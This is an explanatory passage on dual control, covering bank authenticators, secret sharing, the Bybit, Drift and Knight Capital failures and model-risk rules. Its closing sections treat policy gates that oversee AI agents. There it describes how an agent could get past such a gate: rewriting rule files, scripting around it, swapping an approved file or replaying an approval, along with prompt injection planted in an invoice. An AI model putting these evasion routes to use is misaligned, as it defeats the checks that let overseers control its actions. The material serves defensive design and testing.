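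Nash and Poland describe the RGL250, a sealed, battery-powered handheld device that banks used to authenticate payment instructions between branches or banks. A clerk typed in the instruction. Two officers, one from a team called Green and one from a team called Yellow, then read it on the device's small screen and approved it, in either order. The device calculated an eight-digit code from the instruction and a secret key only after both officers had approved.

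The bank could send the instruction and code by telex, fax or telephone. The recipient had the same key and could recalculate the code. If somebody had changed $48,000 to $84,000 on the way, the two codes would almost certainly differ.

Two Green officers could not approve a payment together. The device recognized up to twelve officers and erased its keys if anyone opened the case. Each morning, two managers activated one or two officers from each team, which made it harder for a dishonest officer to arrange for an accomplice to be on duty.

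The clerk didn't have to log in, which breaks Clark and Wilson's rule E3, but the banks held the officers responsible for checking the clerk's work. More seriously, the manufacturer suggested letting a manager in a small branch also act as an authorizing officer, under a second identity. Several thousand of the devices were in use by 1990, and auditors widely accepted them, though Nash and Poland give no figures on fraud.

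### Splitting a key between people

If a device holds a whole key, anyone who extracts the key can produce valid codes without the officers. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a key so that any two of three people, for example, can rebuild it, while a single share reveals nothing about it.

The method works with remainders. Modulo 17, every number is replaced by its remainder after division by 17, so 19 becomes 2. Suppose the secret is 9. A trusted dealer picks a random slope, here 5, and draws the line f(x) = 9 + 5x, whose value at x = 0 is the secret. The three directors receive these shares:

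- f(1) = 14
- f(2) = 19, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 24, which becomes 7

The dealer then destroys the secret and the slope. Two points determine a line, so any two directors can work out the slope and follow the line back to x = 0. When a result is negative, they add 17.

| Shares used | Slope | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| 14 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2 | 2 − 14 = −12, which becomes 5 | 14 − 5 = 9 |
| 2 at x = 2 and 7 at x = 3 | 7 − 2 = 5 | 2 − (2 × 5) = −8, which becomes 9 |
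| 14 at x = 1 and 7 at x = 3 | (7 − 14) ÷ 2; −7 becomes 10, and 10 ÷ 2 = 5 | 14 − 5 = 9 |

The director with the share 14 knows only that the secret plus the slope makes 14. A secret of 0 would fit a slope of 14, a secret of 1 a slope of 13, and so on for all 17 possible secrets. Since the dealer chose the slope at random, her share doesn't make any of them more likely. Real systems use an enormous prime in place of 17, so that nobody can find the secret by guessing. For a quorum of three, the dealer replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

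Shamir's example was a company that signs its checks digitally. Any three executives put their cards into a signing device, which rebuilds the key, signs the check and then destroys the key. The device briefly holds the whole key, so if somebody has tampered with the device, it can keep a copy and sign any number of further checks.

Threshold signatures let the directors sign a message without rebuilding the key. Each director's computer uses its share of the key to calculate part of a signature on that message, and software combines enough of these parts into a complete signature. The bank checks it like any other signature. The directors approve only that message, instead of unlocking a key that can sign anything.

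*Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) gives 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 as common choices. With 2-of-3, the owner can lose one key and still reach the money, but a thief needs only two. With 3-of-5, the owner can lose two keys and a thief needs three. The paper's model treats 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 as equivalent because both require two-thirds of the keys, which simplifies the mathematics but ignores the two extra keys a thief would have to steal.

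A valid signature shows that enough keys were used, but not that their owners understood the message they signed. Syed, Khan and Akrama (2026) point out in *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* that a quorum can still approve a malicious request if every member trusts the same compromised approval service.

### Code review and production systems

Programmers probably use dual control more often than anyone else. In code review, one programmer proposes a change to a program and another reads it. Programmers can skip this step unless the repository, the system that stores the code, blocks unreviewed changes.

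The SLSA standard (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what such a repository should enforce. Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), released in November 2025 and still current in June 2026, added requirements for writing and reviewing source code. At the highest of the four levels in its *Source* track, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, the line of development from which the organization makes its releases. One other trusted person has to review a change if a trusted person wrote it, and two have to if an outsider did. The standard defines a trusted person as a human, so an AI reviewer doesn't count as one of the two.

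The approval must cover the final version, so if the programmer adds a line after the review, somebody has to review that line as well. The approval also applies only where it was given, so moving reviewed code to another project generally requires another review. The repository must clearly show reviewers what accepting the change will do. If an organization turns off the review requirement, even for an afternoon, it can't claim an unbroken record and has to start again from a later version.

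The standard has one large exception, which lets an organization permanently exempt a "trusted robot", such as a program that updates outside software components, from two-party review. The exemption requires that no one person be able to influence the robot's identity or code. This condition is sensible for a simple script, but an AI agent's behavior can change because of text it reads, even when its code stays the same.

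Code review doesn't cover an engineer who logs in to a running system and deletes a database. For such operations, Google engineers describe multi-party authorization in *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (2020), which requires a colleague to approve a sensitive operation before it goes ahead. The engineers prefer approvals for narrow, specific operations, because an approver who admits someone to a powerful group can't know what that person will do next. They also warn that the requester and the approver usually work on the same kind of centrally managed computer, so an attacker who can take over one may be able to take over both. To reduce this risk, they suggest requiring an additional approval from a separate platform, such as a phone.

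Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider, offers multi-party approval for certain sensitive operations. For example, according to its documentation, if an attacker locks a company out of its AWS account, a team the company named beforehand can approve access to the backups from another account. Changing an active team's members or quorum also requires the team's approval. Otherwise, an administrator could replace the members with people who would approve her requests.

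### Binding the approval to the action

If two directors approve an invoice with just a "yes" in a file, the bookkeeper can reuse that approval for another invoice, or to pay the same one twice. Approval binding means tying an approval to the exact action approved. The approval needs to cover every detail that matters, work only once and expire.

A common way to tie an approval to the exact details is to use a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file. In practice nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint, so if the approval record stores the payment order's fingerprint, the payment program can recalculate it and refuse an order that has changed. In the version-control system Git, each version's identifier is such a fingerprint, so an approval of that identifier covers only that version. An approval of "the main branch" would also cover whatever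 the branch contains later.

An approval can easily fail to cover a detail that matters. European payment rules require the code that authenticates a payment to be specific to its amount and payee, and to become invalid if either changes. That would be enough for most bank transfers, but a Bitcoin transaction spends earlier payments in full and returns the difference as change. An attacker could leave the recipient and amount alone and send the change to himself, or raise the fee, which is whatever the transaction leaves unassigned. *Release-Bound Withdrawal Authorization for Bitcoin Custody* (2026) therefore binds the approval to the complete unsigned transaction.

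Syed and colleagues propose a fuller version for cryptocurrency exchanges. The customer confirms the payment through a service separate from the one that builds the transaction. The signers independently work out what the transaction would do and compare that with the customer's confirmation. Before they sign, another service marks the confirmation as used and deducts the amount from a spending limit in one indivisible operation, so two copies of the request can't both succeed.

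The test program rejected all 1,200 improper requests and accepted 3,000 proper ones. When the confirmation service was deliberately compromised, malicious payments got through, but the spending limit still capped the total. The test used made-up records and one program, with no real transactions to decode and no group of signers. It supports the logic of the checks but provides little evidence about decoding, which is where approvals failed at Bybit.

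### Bybit: three signatures on the wrong transaction

The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that on February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit set out to move ether, the Ethereum network's currency, from a "cold" wallet used for storage to a "warm" one. At least three people had to sign. The web page they used, run by another company, Safe{Wallet}, displayed a routine transfer, but the instruction they signed gave the attackers control of the cold wallet.

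The attackers took 401,347 ether along with other assets. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) puts the total value at more than $1.4 billion, and the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) puts it at about $1.5 billion. This was the largest cryptocurrency theft up to that time.

According to Safe{Wallet}'s own investigation, covered in The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025), the attackers compromised a Safe{Wallet} developer's laptop rather than stealing the signers' keys. They used this access to alter the web page so that, for Bybit's signers only, it swapped in a different transaction just before each signature and restored the original details afterward.

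The signatures were bound to the transaction that took the money, but the screen showed the signers a different one. Requiring three signers didn't help, because all three relied on the same page. The officers who used the RGL250 had read each payment on the sealed device that produced the code, so an attacker would have had to tamper with the device itself.

Bybit's signers had separate hardware devices for their keys. As an expert quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* says, they approved without checking the full details there, but Rivas and colleagues show that this check would have been hard. The two transactions looked much alike on such devices, and the important part appeared as a long string of characters. The main warning sign was an unusual type of operation, but Bybit had legitimately used the same type that January.

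They suggest that a simpler wallet, able only to make transfers, could have shown the signers something readable and might have prevented the theft. An internal service that checked each transaction against fixed rules might also have prevented it. I would put more weight on these measures than on telling signers to be careful.

Thieves took far more, about $6.3 billion, from the exchange Binance in October 2026, according to *Binance Hit by Record-Breaking $6.3bn Hack in Largest Crypto Heist* (Poireault, 2026). Binance's first account, as Syed and colleagues summarize it, reported no evidence of leaked wallet keys there either. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that the company's later post-mortem described compromised employee devices, compromised internal AI tools and an "advanced transaction-authorisation method".

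### Drift: approvals that never expired

The theft from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana network, shows why approvals should expire. Two of five council members could make any administrative change, with immediate effect. A signed Solana transaction normally expires within minutes, but a feature called a durable nonce, meant for people who need to sign offline, keeps it valid indefinitely.

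BlockSec's *Drift Protocol Incident* (2026) reconstructs what happened from public records. By March 23, 2026, the attacker had apparently misled two members into signing transactions of this kind. Four days later Drift changed the council's membership, which canceled those approvals, but by March 30 the attacker seems to have collected new ones. On April 1 the attacker used them to take administrative control of the platform and then withdrew about $285 million in roughly 12 minutes.

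With ordinary transactions, the attacker would have had to act within minutes of tricking each signer. A compulsory delay before administrative changes took effect would also have given the other three members a chance to notice the takeover and stop it. BlockSec published its analysis two days after the theft, before Drift had released a full account, so the details of how the attacker misled the signers remain uncertain.

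### Between the check and the action

Even a correct check can be out of date by the time a system acts on it. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In the classic case, a program with more privileges than the user checks that the user is allowed to write to a file, then opens the file by name. Between the two steps, the user makes the name point to a different file, and the program changes a file the user had no permission to change.

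The firm has the same gap if its directors approve "the payment in folder 117" on Monday and the treasurer pays whatever is in the folder on Friday. Tying the approval to a fingerprint of the order closes this gap. But the directors also relied on facts that aren't in the order, and those may have changed by Friday. The firm may have returned the machine, or one of the directors may have left. The payment program therefore has to check these facts again when it pays, and do the check and the payment as one operation where it can.

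AI agents leave many such gaps because they read something with one tool call and act on it with another. Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, examined 66 office, travel and banking tasks by hand and found a possible gap in 56. In one test, combining pairs of tool calls into single operations cut the average time between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 seconds, which leaves an attacker much less time but doesn't eliminate the gap.

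### Emergency override

A rule that requires two people to approve an action can do harm when only one is available. A nurse may need the record of an unconscious patient who isn't assigned to her, or an engineer may need to repair a failing service at three in the morning. Many systems therefore have an emergency override, often called "break glass" after the instructions on fire alarms.

Google's book recommends restricting the override to the few people responsible for keeping a service running, monitoring every use closely and testing it regularly. Google Cloud's Binary Authorization can block software that lacks the required approvals, but a user can add a label to deploy it anyway, and the system records this in an audit log. The control then detects unapproved deployments instead of preventing them, and it works only if somebody other than the user reads the log soon afterward and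 asks what the emergency was.

Overrides can easily become routine. Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg studied the access logs of a hospital records system in 2006 and found that staff used the exception mechanism too often for it to count as an exception. The log was too large to audit for misuse, and many of the reasons staff gave were standard phrases or uninformative. The staff weren't necessarily doing anything wrong, because people will use an override every day if the normal rules don't give them the access their jobs require. Dishonest uses are then hard to distinguish from the rest.

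A firm can reduce the problem by counting overrides and changing the ordinary rules when the same reason keeps coming up. It can also make the emergency power to stop an action easier to use than the power to release one. Syed and colleagues describe a design in which an alert can pause payments but never approve one, and they warn that a pause function must not become a way to transfer funds. One director could safely have the power to freeze the $48,000 payment at any hour. But if she can also send it alone by declaring an emergency, the firm no longer has dual control over its payments.

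## Programs that trade, deploy code and decide cases

At many firms, a program now checks invoices that a manager used to approve. It compares the purchase order, the storekeeper's record of what arrived and the supplier's invoice, which accountants call a three-way match. For the $48,000 machine, the program checks that all three documents name the same supplier, that the firm ordered one machine and received one, and that the invoice shows the agreed price. If everything matches, the program approves the invoice, enters it in the ledger and adds the payment to that night's instructions to the bank. If something differs, it sends the invoice to a clerk.

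One program now matches, approves, records and pays invoices, a combination no auditor would accept in an employee. But a fixed program gains nothing from a false payment, and it checks the thousandth invoice the same way as the first. If the bookkeeper types $84,000 for a $48,000 order, the program stops the payment. The risk has moved to the people who write, configure, install and monitor the program.

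Most matching programs allow small differences, such as those caused by freight charges. With a tolerance of 2 percent, the program would pay up to $48,960 for the machine. Whoever can change the tolerance has considerable power over the firm's money, although changing it doesn't look like approving a payment.

| What one person controls | What that person could do alone | The division that stops it |
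|---|---|---|
| The program's code | Add a line that pays one supplier without a match | Another programmer reviews the change and someone else installs it |
| The tolerance | Raise it to 100 percent, so that a $95,000 invoice passes | Someone outside purchasing approves the new setting |
| The orders and delivery records | Order a machine from an accomplice and record a delivery that never happened | Different people enter the two records |
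| The mismatched invoices | Clear a padded invoice from an accomplice by hand | The clerk who clears mismatches needs the buyer's agreement |
| The alerts | Switch off the warning about unusual payments | The people who monitor the program don't maintain it |

The storekeeper's job has also changed, because the storekeeper's entry is now the last step a person takes before payment. When a manager approved invoices, she might have asked where the machine was.

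Clark and Wilson's rule E4, which bars whoever certifies a program from running it, was meant for this situation. The rule matters more as the program does more, because one mistake can affect every transaction until somebody stops the program. Code review covers only part of the problem, since somebody still has to install the reviewed code on the right machines.

### Knight Capital: the eighth server

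Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about 10 percent of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, one of its programs bought and sold shares by mistake for about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The SEC published its findings in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied them.

The program, called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to the exchanges. Knight was adding code to SMARS for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. It also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg.

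Power Peg originally counted the shares it bought or sold so it would stop once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved this counting to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. Without the count, Power Peg would keep sending child orders indefinitely. The defect did no harm for seven years because nothing set the flag.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers that ran SMARS. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review, though other groups at the firm had written procedures for their own code.

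On August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag switched on Power Peg. In response to 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of child orders and made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others.

Knight had several chances to notice the problem. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". The first came almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an internal account, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account held positions from several sources.

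The technology team then suspected the new code and made things worse by removing it from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth.

The SEC concluded that a "simple double-check" of the installation could have prevented the event. That seems right, provided the second technician checked all eight servers rather than just the first technician's list. Reviewing the new code again wouldn't have helped, because it worked wherever Knight had installed it. A program that compared the code on the eight servers could have found the difference in seconds, whereas a person might have assumed that a colleague had done the job properly.

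Even without that check, the loss could have been much smaller. Knight checked orders before they reached SMARS but had no adequate check on the orders that came out. The SEC suggested comparing the two. Since 212 orders went in and millions came out, even a rough comparison would have revealed the problem.

### Limits under the broker's own control

Knight had broken the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which was adopted in November 2010. Only brokers and other members can trade directly on an exchange, but a broker may let customers send orders under its identifier. If a customer's program goes wrong, the broker may have to cover the trades. Customers who trade at high speed also have a reason to prefer loose limits, or none, because checking orders takes time.

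The rule therefore requires the broker to set credit or capital limits in advance and to reject orders that would exceed them. The broker must also reject orders that are the wrong size or price, or that look like duplicates. These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control" (*17 CFR § 240.15c3–5*, 2011), so the broker decides how much risk to accept on the trades the customer chooses.

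The one exception is that a broker may hand over some of the controls that enforce trading regulations to a customer that is itself a registered broker, if that customer knows more about the person behind the order. The broker must first investigate the customer thoroughly and sign a written contract with it, and the broker remains responsible. It can't hand over the financial limits.

The rule also covers a broker's own trading systems, so it applied to SMARS. The SEC found that Knight had no firm-wide capital limit that could stop orders automatically. The internal account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to SMARS. Knight also lacked adequate controls against erroneous orders at the last point before orders reached the market, where the rule required such controls.

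Knight had missed this in its annual review and certification. The rule requires a broker to review its controls every year and its chief executive to certify that they comply. In its reviews, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a statement that Knight had "processes" for complying, without noticing that this wasn't the certification the rule required.

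Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test to quote real prices on Monday and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but didn't ask whether its other systems could send bad orders.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule. The penalty was much smaller than the trading loss, which probably influenced other brokers more.

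The rule keeps the limits out of customers' control, but it doesn't require different people inside the broker to set the limits and run the trading. A broker that trades for itself, as many do, has to make that division on its own. Some brokers have also given up control to suppliers. FINRA's *Market Access*, a page of findings from the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes firms that relied on a vendor's tools without understanding how they worked, let a trading platform choose their limits, or weren't sure what their limits were.

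### Independent validation of bank models

Anyone can check a three-way match by comparing the three documents. A model that estimates how likely a borrower is to default is harder to check. If it estimates a 4 percent chance and the borrower repays, the estimate may still have been wrong. A second person can tell little from one result, so banks have a second party examine the model itself.

The main US guidance on this was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued in 2011. Its central idea was "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines this as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. Effective challenge depends on those parties' incentives, competence and influence.

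The *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted in 2017, describes who should validate a bank's models. Validators should generally not have built the model or use it, and should have no stake in whether it passes. They need technical skill and some knowledge of the business that uses the model. They also need the authority to challenge its developers, and a manager with enough standing to make sure the bank acts on their findings. If validation turns up serious faults, then until the bank has fixed them it should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight limits.

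The FDIC wanted banks to judge the independence of model validators by what they did, including whether the bank had ever changed a model because of their work, and didn't accept a separate department as proof. By that test, Barings' internal auditors were competent and somewhat independent in 1994 but had too little influence, since Leeson still had his back-office duties when the bank failed.

The people who use a model can also criticize it, but the FDIC warned that they are less likely to question a result that benefits them. For example, a lending team that earns bonuses for new loans will notice when the model turns down good customers, but may be slower to notice when it accepts bad ones.

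On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance keeps the principle of effective challenge, under which reviewers should have expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. It drops the expectation that banks review every model at least once a year, and lets the timing depend on the model. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring the guidance, but they may still act if poor management of a model breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

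The new guidance also has a narrower scope. It excludes fixed, rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so it wouldn't cover the three-way match. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves banks to choose suitable controls for them. A bank could therefore replace its matching program with an AI agent and neither would be covered, but a statistical model that scored the same invoices for fraud probably would be. According to KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

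### The right to a human decision

When a program decides about a person instead of an invoice, European law may give that person a right to human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of a loan is the usual example. People have a right not to be subject to such decisions, with three exceptions:

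- the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the organization;
- EU or national law authorizes it and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

Under the contract and consent exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the automated decision. The article sets tighter limits on using sensitive data, such as health records. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording it to list when organizations may make automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

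This is closer to a right of appeal than to dual control. The bank's program can refuse the loan first, and a human may become involved only if the applicant asks. The article also doesn't require this human to be independent of the people who built or run the program. It doesn't protect a supplier that is a company, because the GDPR protects only individuals.

### Two people for a biometric match

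The EU's AI Act goes further in one narrow case, remote biometric identification. These systems identify people, usually from a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical features with a database. Under paragraph 5 of the European Commission's *Article 14*, an organization using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

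The rule doesn't cover one-to-one verification, where a system only confirms that someone is who they claim to be, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes in its text of the Act. Unlocking a phone with a face is therefore outside it. The rule also doesn't cover systems that aren't remote. The European Commission's example is a camera that people must step in front of to enter a stadium, which checks them against a list of banned fans.

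In law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, the two-person requirement doesn't apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police and border agencies are among the most likely users of such systems, so this exception could remove much of the rule's practical effect.

The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14. Systems on the market by the new date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterward, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

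The word "separately" should rule out a second officer who signs below the first without checking the match. But a recital, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that one of the two may be the person operating the system, and that it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. Such a log can record that two people confirmed a match and when, but not whether the second person compared the faces.

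### Does the human only ratify?

Critics of these arrangements object that a person who reviews a fast program's decisions may approve them without really checking them. If the program matches 2,000 invoices a day and one reviewer has to approve them all in eight hours, she has about 14 seconds for each. She sees the program's answer before forming her own, the answer is nearly always right, and disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. When something goes wrong, the firm can still say that a human approved it.

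Knight is an extreme case of the problem. SMARS made about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have approved them individually. Knight's main risk monitor couldn't stop orders and depended entirely on staff watching a screen. The screen didn't show the limits, so staff had to memorize them, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

European regulators and courts have said that a human who only ratifies a decision doesn't count as human involvement. In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that an organization can't escape Article 22 of the GDPR by inventing human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders. Although the lender formally made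 the decision, the court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

The AI Act requires high-risk systems, a category that includes many used for hiring and credit scoring, to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard a result or stop the system, and the Act mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These requirements also start in December 2027 for most such uses.

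It is easier to check whether a reviewer has a stop button than whether she would press it at the right time. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests for the Act's requirements, from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. Knight's risk monitor would probably have passed a checklist, since senior staff were watching it and saw the positions grow.

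Guidance from the FDIC, a US bank regulator, told banks to track how often staff override a model and whether the overrides improve the results. A high override rate suggests that the model needs work. A rate near zero may mean either that the model is excellent or that nobody is checking its output.

The SEC's answer in the market access rule is the most convincing for fast programs, because people set the limits beforehand, when they have time to think, and software enforces them on every order. The same approach would work for the firm's invoices. The treasurer could set a daily limit of $500,000 on automatic payments, in a separate program that the people who maintain the matching program can't change. If a bad update starts paying every invoice twice, the payments stop at $500,000, and she has a reason to investigate what the program has been doing.

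## A policy gate between an AI agent and its actions

Suppose the firm replaces its matching program with an AI agent. Reviewers can no longer tell from the code what the agent will do, because the model chooses its steps as it goes. The usual solution is to let the model only propose actions. Within ordinary software that the model can't alter, a policy gate decides whether each action goes ahead, and another part carries out the approved actions.

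### One payment through the gate

Suppose the agent has read the supplier's invoice and its next output is a request to pay it. The payment then goes through six steps:

1. The model outputs a structured request that names the operation ("pay"), the supplier, the bank account, the amount and the invoice number.
2. The gate checks that the operation is on its list and that every field has a proper value.
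3. The gate compares the fields with records that the agent can't change. The account must be the one on file for that supplier, the order and the delivery must match the invoice, and nobody may have paid it already.
4. The gate returns a verdict, which is to allow the payment, refuse it or refer it to a person. The firm requires two directors to approve anything above $25,000, so the gate refers this one, and both approve.
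5. The executor, a separate program that holds the bank credentials, confirms that the order is still the one the directors approved. It marks the approval as used and sends the payment.
6. A log that the agent can't edit records the request, the verdict, the approvals and the result.

If the invoice contains planted text with new bank details, the model may well copy the new account number into its request. The gate refuses the payment at step 3 because the number doesn't match the supplier's record. This check doesn't depend on detecting the attack or determining why the model made the request.

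This protection works only when the gate can compare a request with reliable records. If the agent is also allowed to edit supplier records, it can change the account before requesting the payment, and everything will match. If the storekeeper recorded a delivery that never happened, the gate will pass the payment, just as the matching program would have.

### The reference monitor's three requirements

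A policy gate is a kind of reference monitor, so it has to be tamper-proof, always in use and small enough to verify.

Many agents can edit files and run commands. If the gate keeps its rules in a file that the agent's user account can change, the agent can rewrite them. The gate, its rules and its log therefore have to be kept where the agent can't change them.

The second requirement is harder to meet. An agent that can run programs can write a script that contacts the bank's website directly, without making a tool call for the gate to inspect. Giving the bank credentials only to the executor is enough to protect payments, but a script could still delete files or send the customer list to a stranger. The gate therefore needs to control every route out of the agent's environment, which in practice means confining the agent with the operating system or a virtual machine.

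The gate can be small because it doesn't need to contain a language model. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built and tested a system with 1,635 lines of Python and 17 rules, which a careful reader could get through in a day or two. But the system runs on Windows, which is far too large for anyone to verify completely.

### Jing's experiment

Jing, an independent researcher, divided the work among four components. A planner drafts actions. A gate marks each one "allow", "ask" or "deny". "Ask" means a person must approve the action on the spot, and no response counts as a refusal. An executor runs only what the gate has cleared, after checking the approval again. An auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved. The design assumes that an attacker already controls the agent and can make it propose anything, but can't write to the gate,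 the rules or the log.

Of the benchmark's 313 cases, 54 are ordinary tasks, 74 are openly dangerous operations, 122 are dangerous operations disguised to get past the rules, and 31 are attempts to misuse an approval. In the remaining 32, Jing broke something on purpose, such as the rules file, to see whether the system would refuse to act.

Jing compared eight versions, from no gate to the complete system inside an operating-system sandbox, which restricts the files a program can change, no matter what commands it uses. Five of the disguised commands could not have run, so the attack success rates cover the other 117. The table shows the four main versions.

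| Version | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Openly dangerous operations allowed | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Gate that matches text strings | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| Full architecture | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| Full architecture and sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

These rates count "ask" as "allow", as if the agent had approved its own request. This is a sensible worst case for an agent running unattended, but fewer attacks would succeed if a careful person answered the requests. Even so, the complete system returned "allow" or "ask" for nearly a quarter of the openly dangerous operations, a much weaker result than the 7.7 percent for disguised ones.

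The sandbox accounts for a large part of the gain. Of the 117 disguised attacks, the string-matching gate stopped 64 that had succeeded under direct execution. The components Jing added to complete the architecture stopped another 15, and the sandbox then stopped 27 more. Jing notes that crediting the whole reduction to the architecture would have been misleading.

The sandbox also caused all the refusals of ordinary tasks. The gate allowed the agent to write in its working folder and a temporary area, but the sandbox allowed only the working folder. Six of the 54 tasks got past the gate and then failed. Making the two sets of permissions match should fix most of these failures.

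The 7.7 percent comes from a model of how the sandbox would behave. Jing later actually ran 94 of the disguised commands. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, five (7.6 percent) took effect. The close match is partly luck, because the model had predicted none of those five. One of them deleted a file outside the agent's working folder, which the sandbox should have prevented.

The gate was tamper-proof only while the sandbox was on. Jing also ran the same commands with the sandbox off, and 45 of the 88 went from refused to executed. In an early attempt at this test, two commands reached the working installation and deleted a protected file.

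The experiment used one computer and one operating system. Jing wrote both the defenses and the attacks, although the attacks were fixed before the tests began. The experiment didn't cover several agents working together against the gate, or measure what happens when an agent asks a person for wider access and the person agrees.

### Telling the model to ask first

A much simpler approach is to instruct the model to ask for approval before doing anything dangerous. Jing gave this instruction to Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra, then had each model rule on 150 of the cases five times. Together, the models permitted 78.1 percent of the dangerous operations and 94.7 percent of the disguised ones.

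Here too, Jing counted a request for approval as permission, so the 78.1 percent overstates how often the models ignored the instruction. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on dangerous operations, yet about a third of its answers across all cases were requests for approval, as the instruction required. The 78.1 percent does show what would happen if only the agent were there to answer such requests.

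The models were also inconsistent. With the randomness setting at zero, each model gave the same ruling all five times in only 49 to 71 percent of cases. GPT-6 Astra treated the words "please execute this" as authorization. A fixed rule can also be wrong, but it gives the same answer every time, however politely the request is worded.

### Approvals for one exact action

Jing's tests found two failures of approval binding in the system. In the first, the gate checked a fingerprint of the agent's request but not of the file the request would run. An agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace its contents and have the executor run the replacement. In a live test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file.

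Jing changed the executor to recalculate the file's fingerprint just before running it, and none of the seven swaps worked after that. In the benchmark, this check raised the share of blocked tampering attempts from 61.3 to 90.3 percent.

The second defect let an agent reuse an approval. The system blocked only 77.8 percent of these attempts until Jing made each approval valid for a single use, and then it blocked them all. The log recorded a reused approval as an ordinary one, so an auditor would have seen nothing wrong. Reviewing the design had revealed neither defect. Jing found both with tests that ran the swapped file and replayed the old approval.

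When eight processes wrote to the log at once, it lost about 31 percent of the records without any warning. A lock fixed this but made each write about four and a half times slower.

Two other proposals center on single-use approvals. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a grant that covers one fully specified action. In its example, a treasury request allows a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to an approved recipient. The agent settles on 7,500, and the grant covers only that transfer. Changing the recipient invalidates the grant, and the system rechecks the policies and evidence when somebody tries to use it.

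In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts to use the same grant produced exactly one transfer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the grant doesn't show that the evidence is true or that every payment must go through the system.

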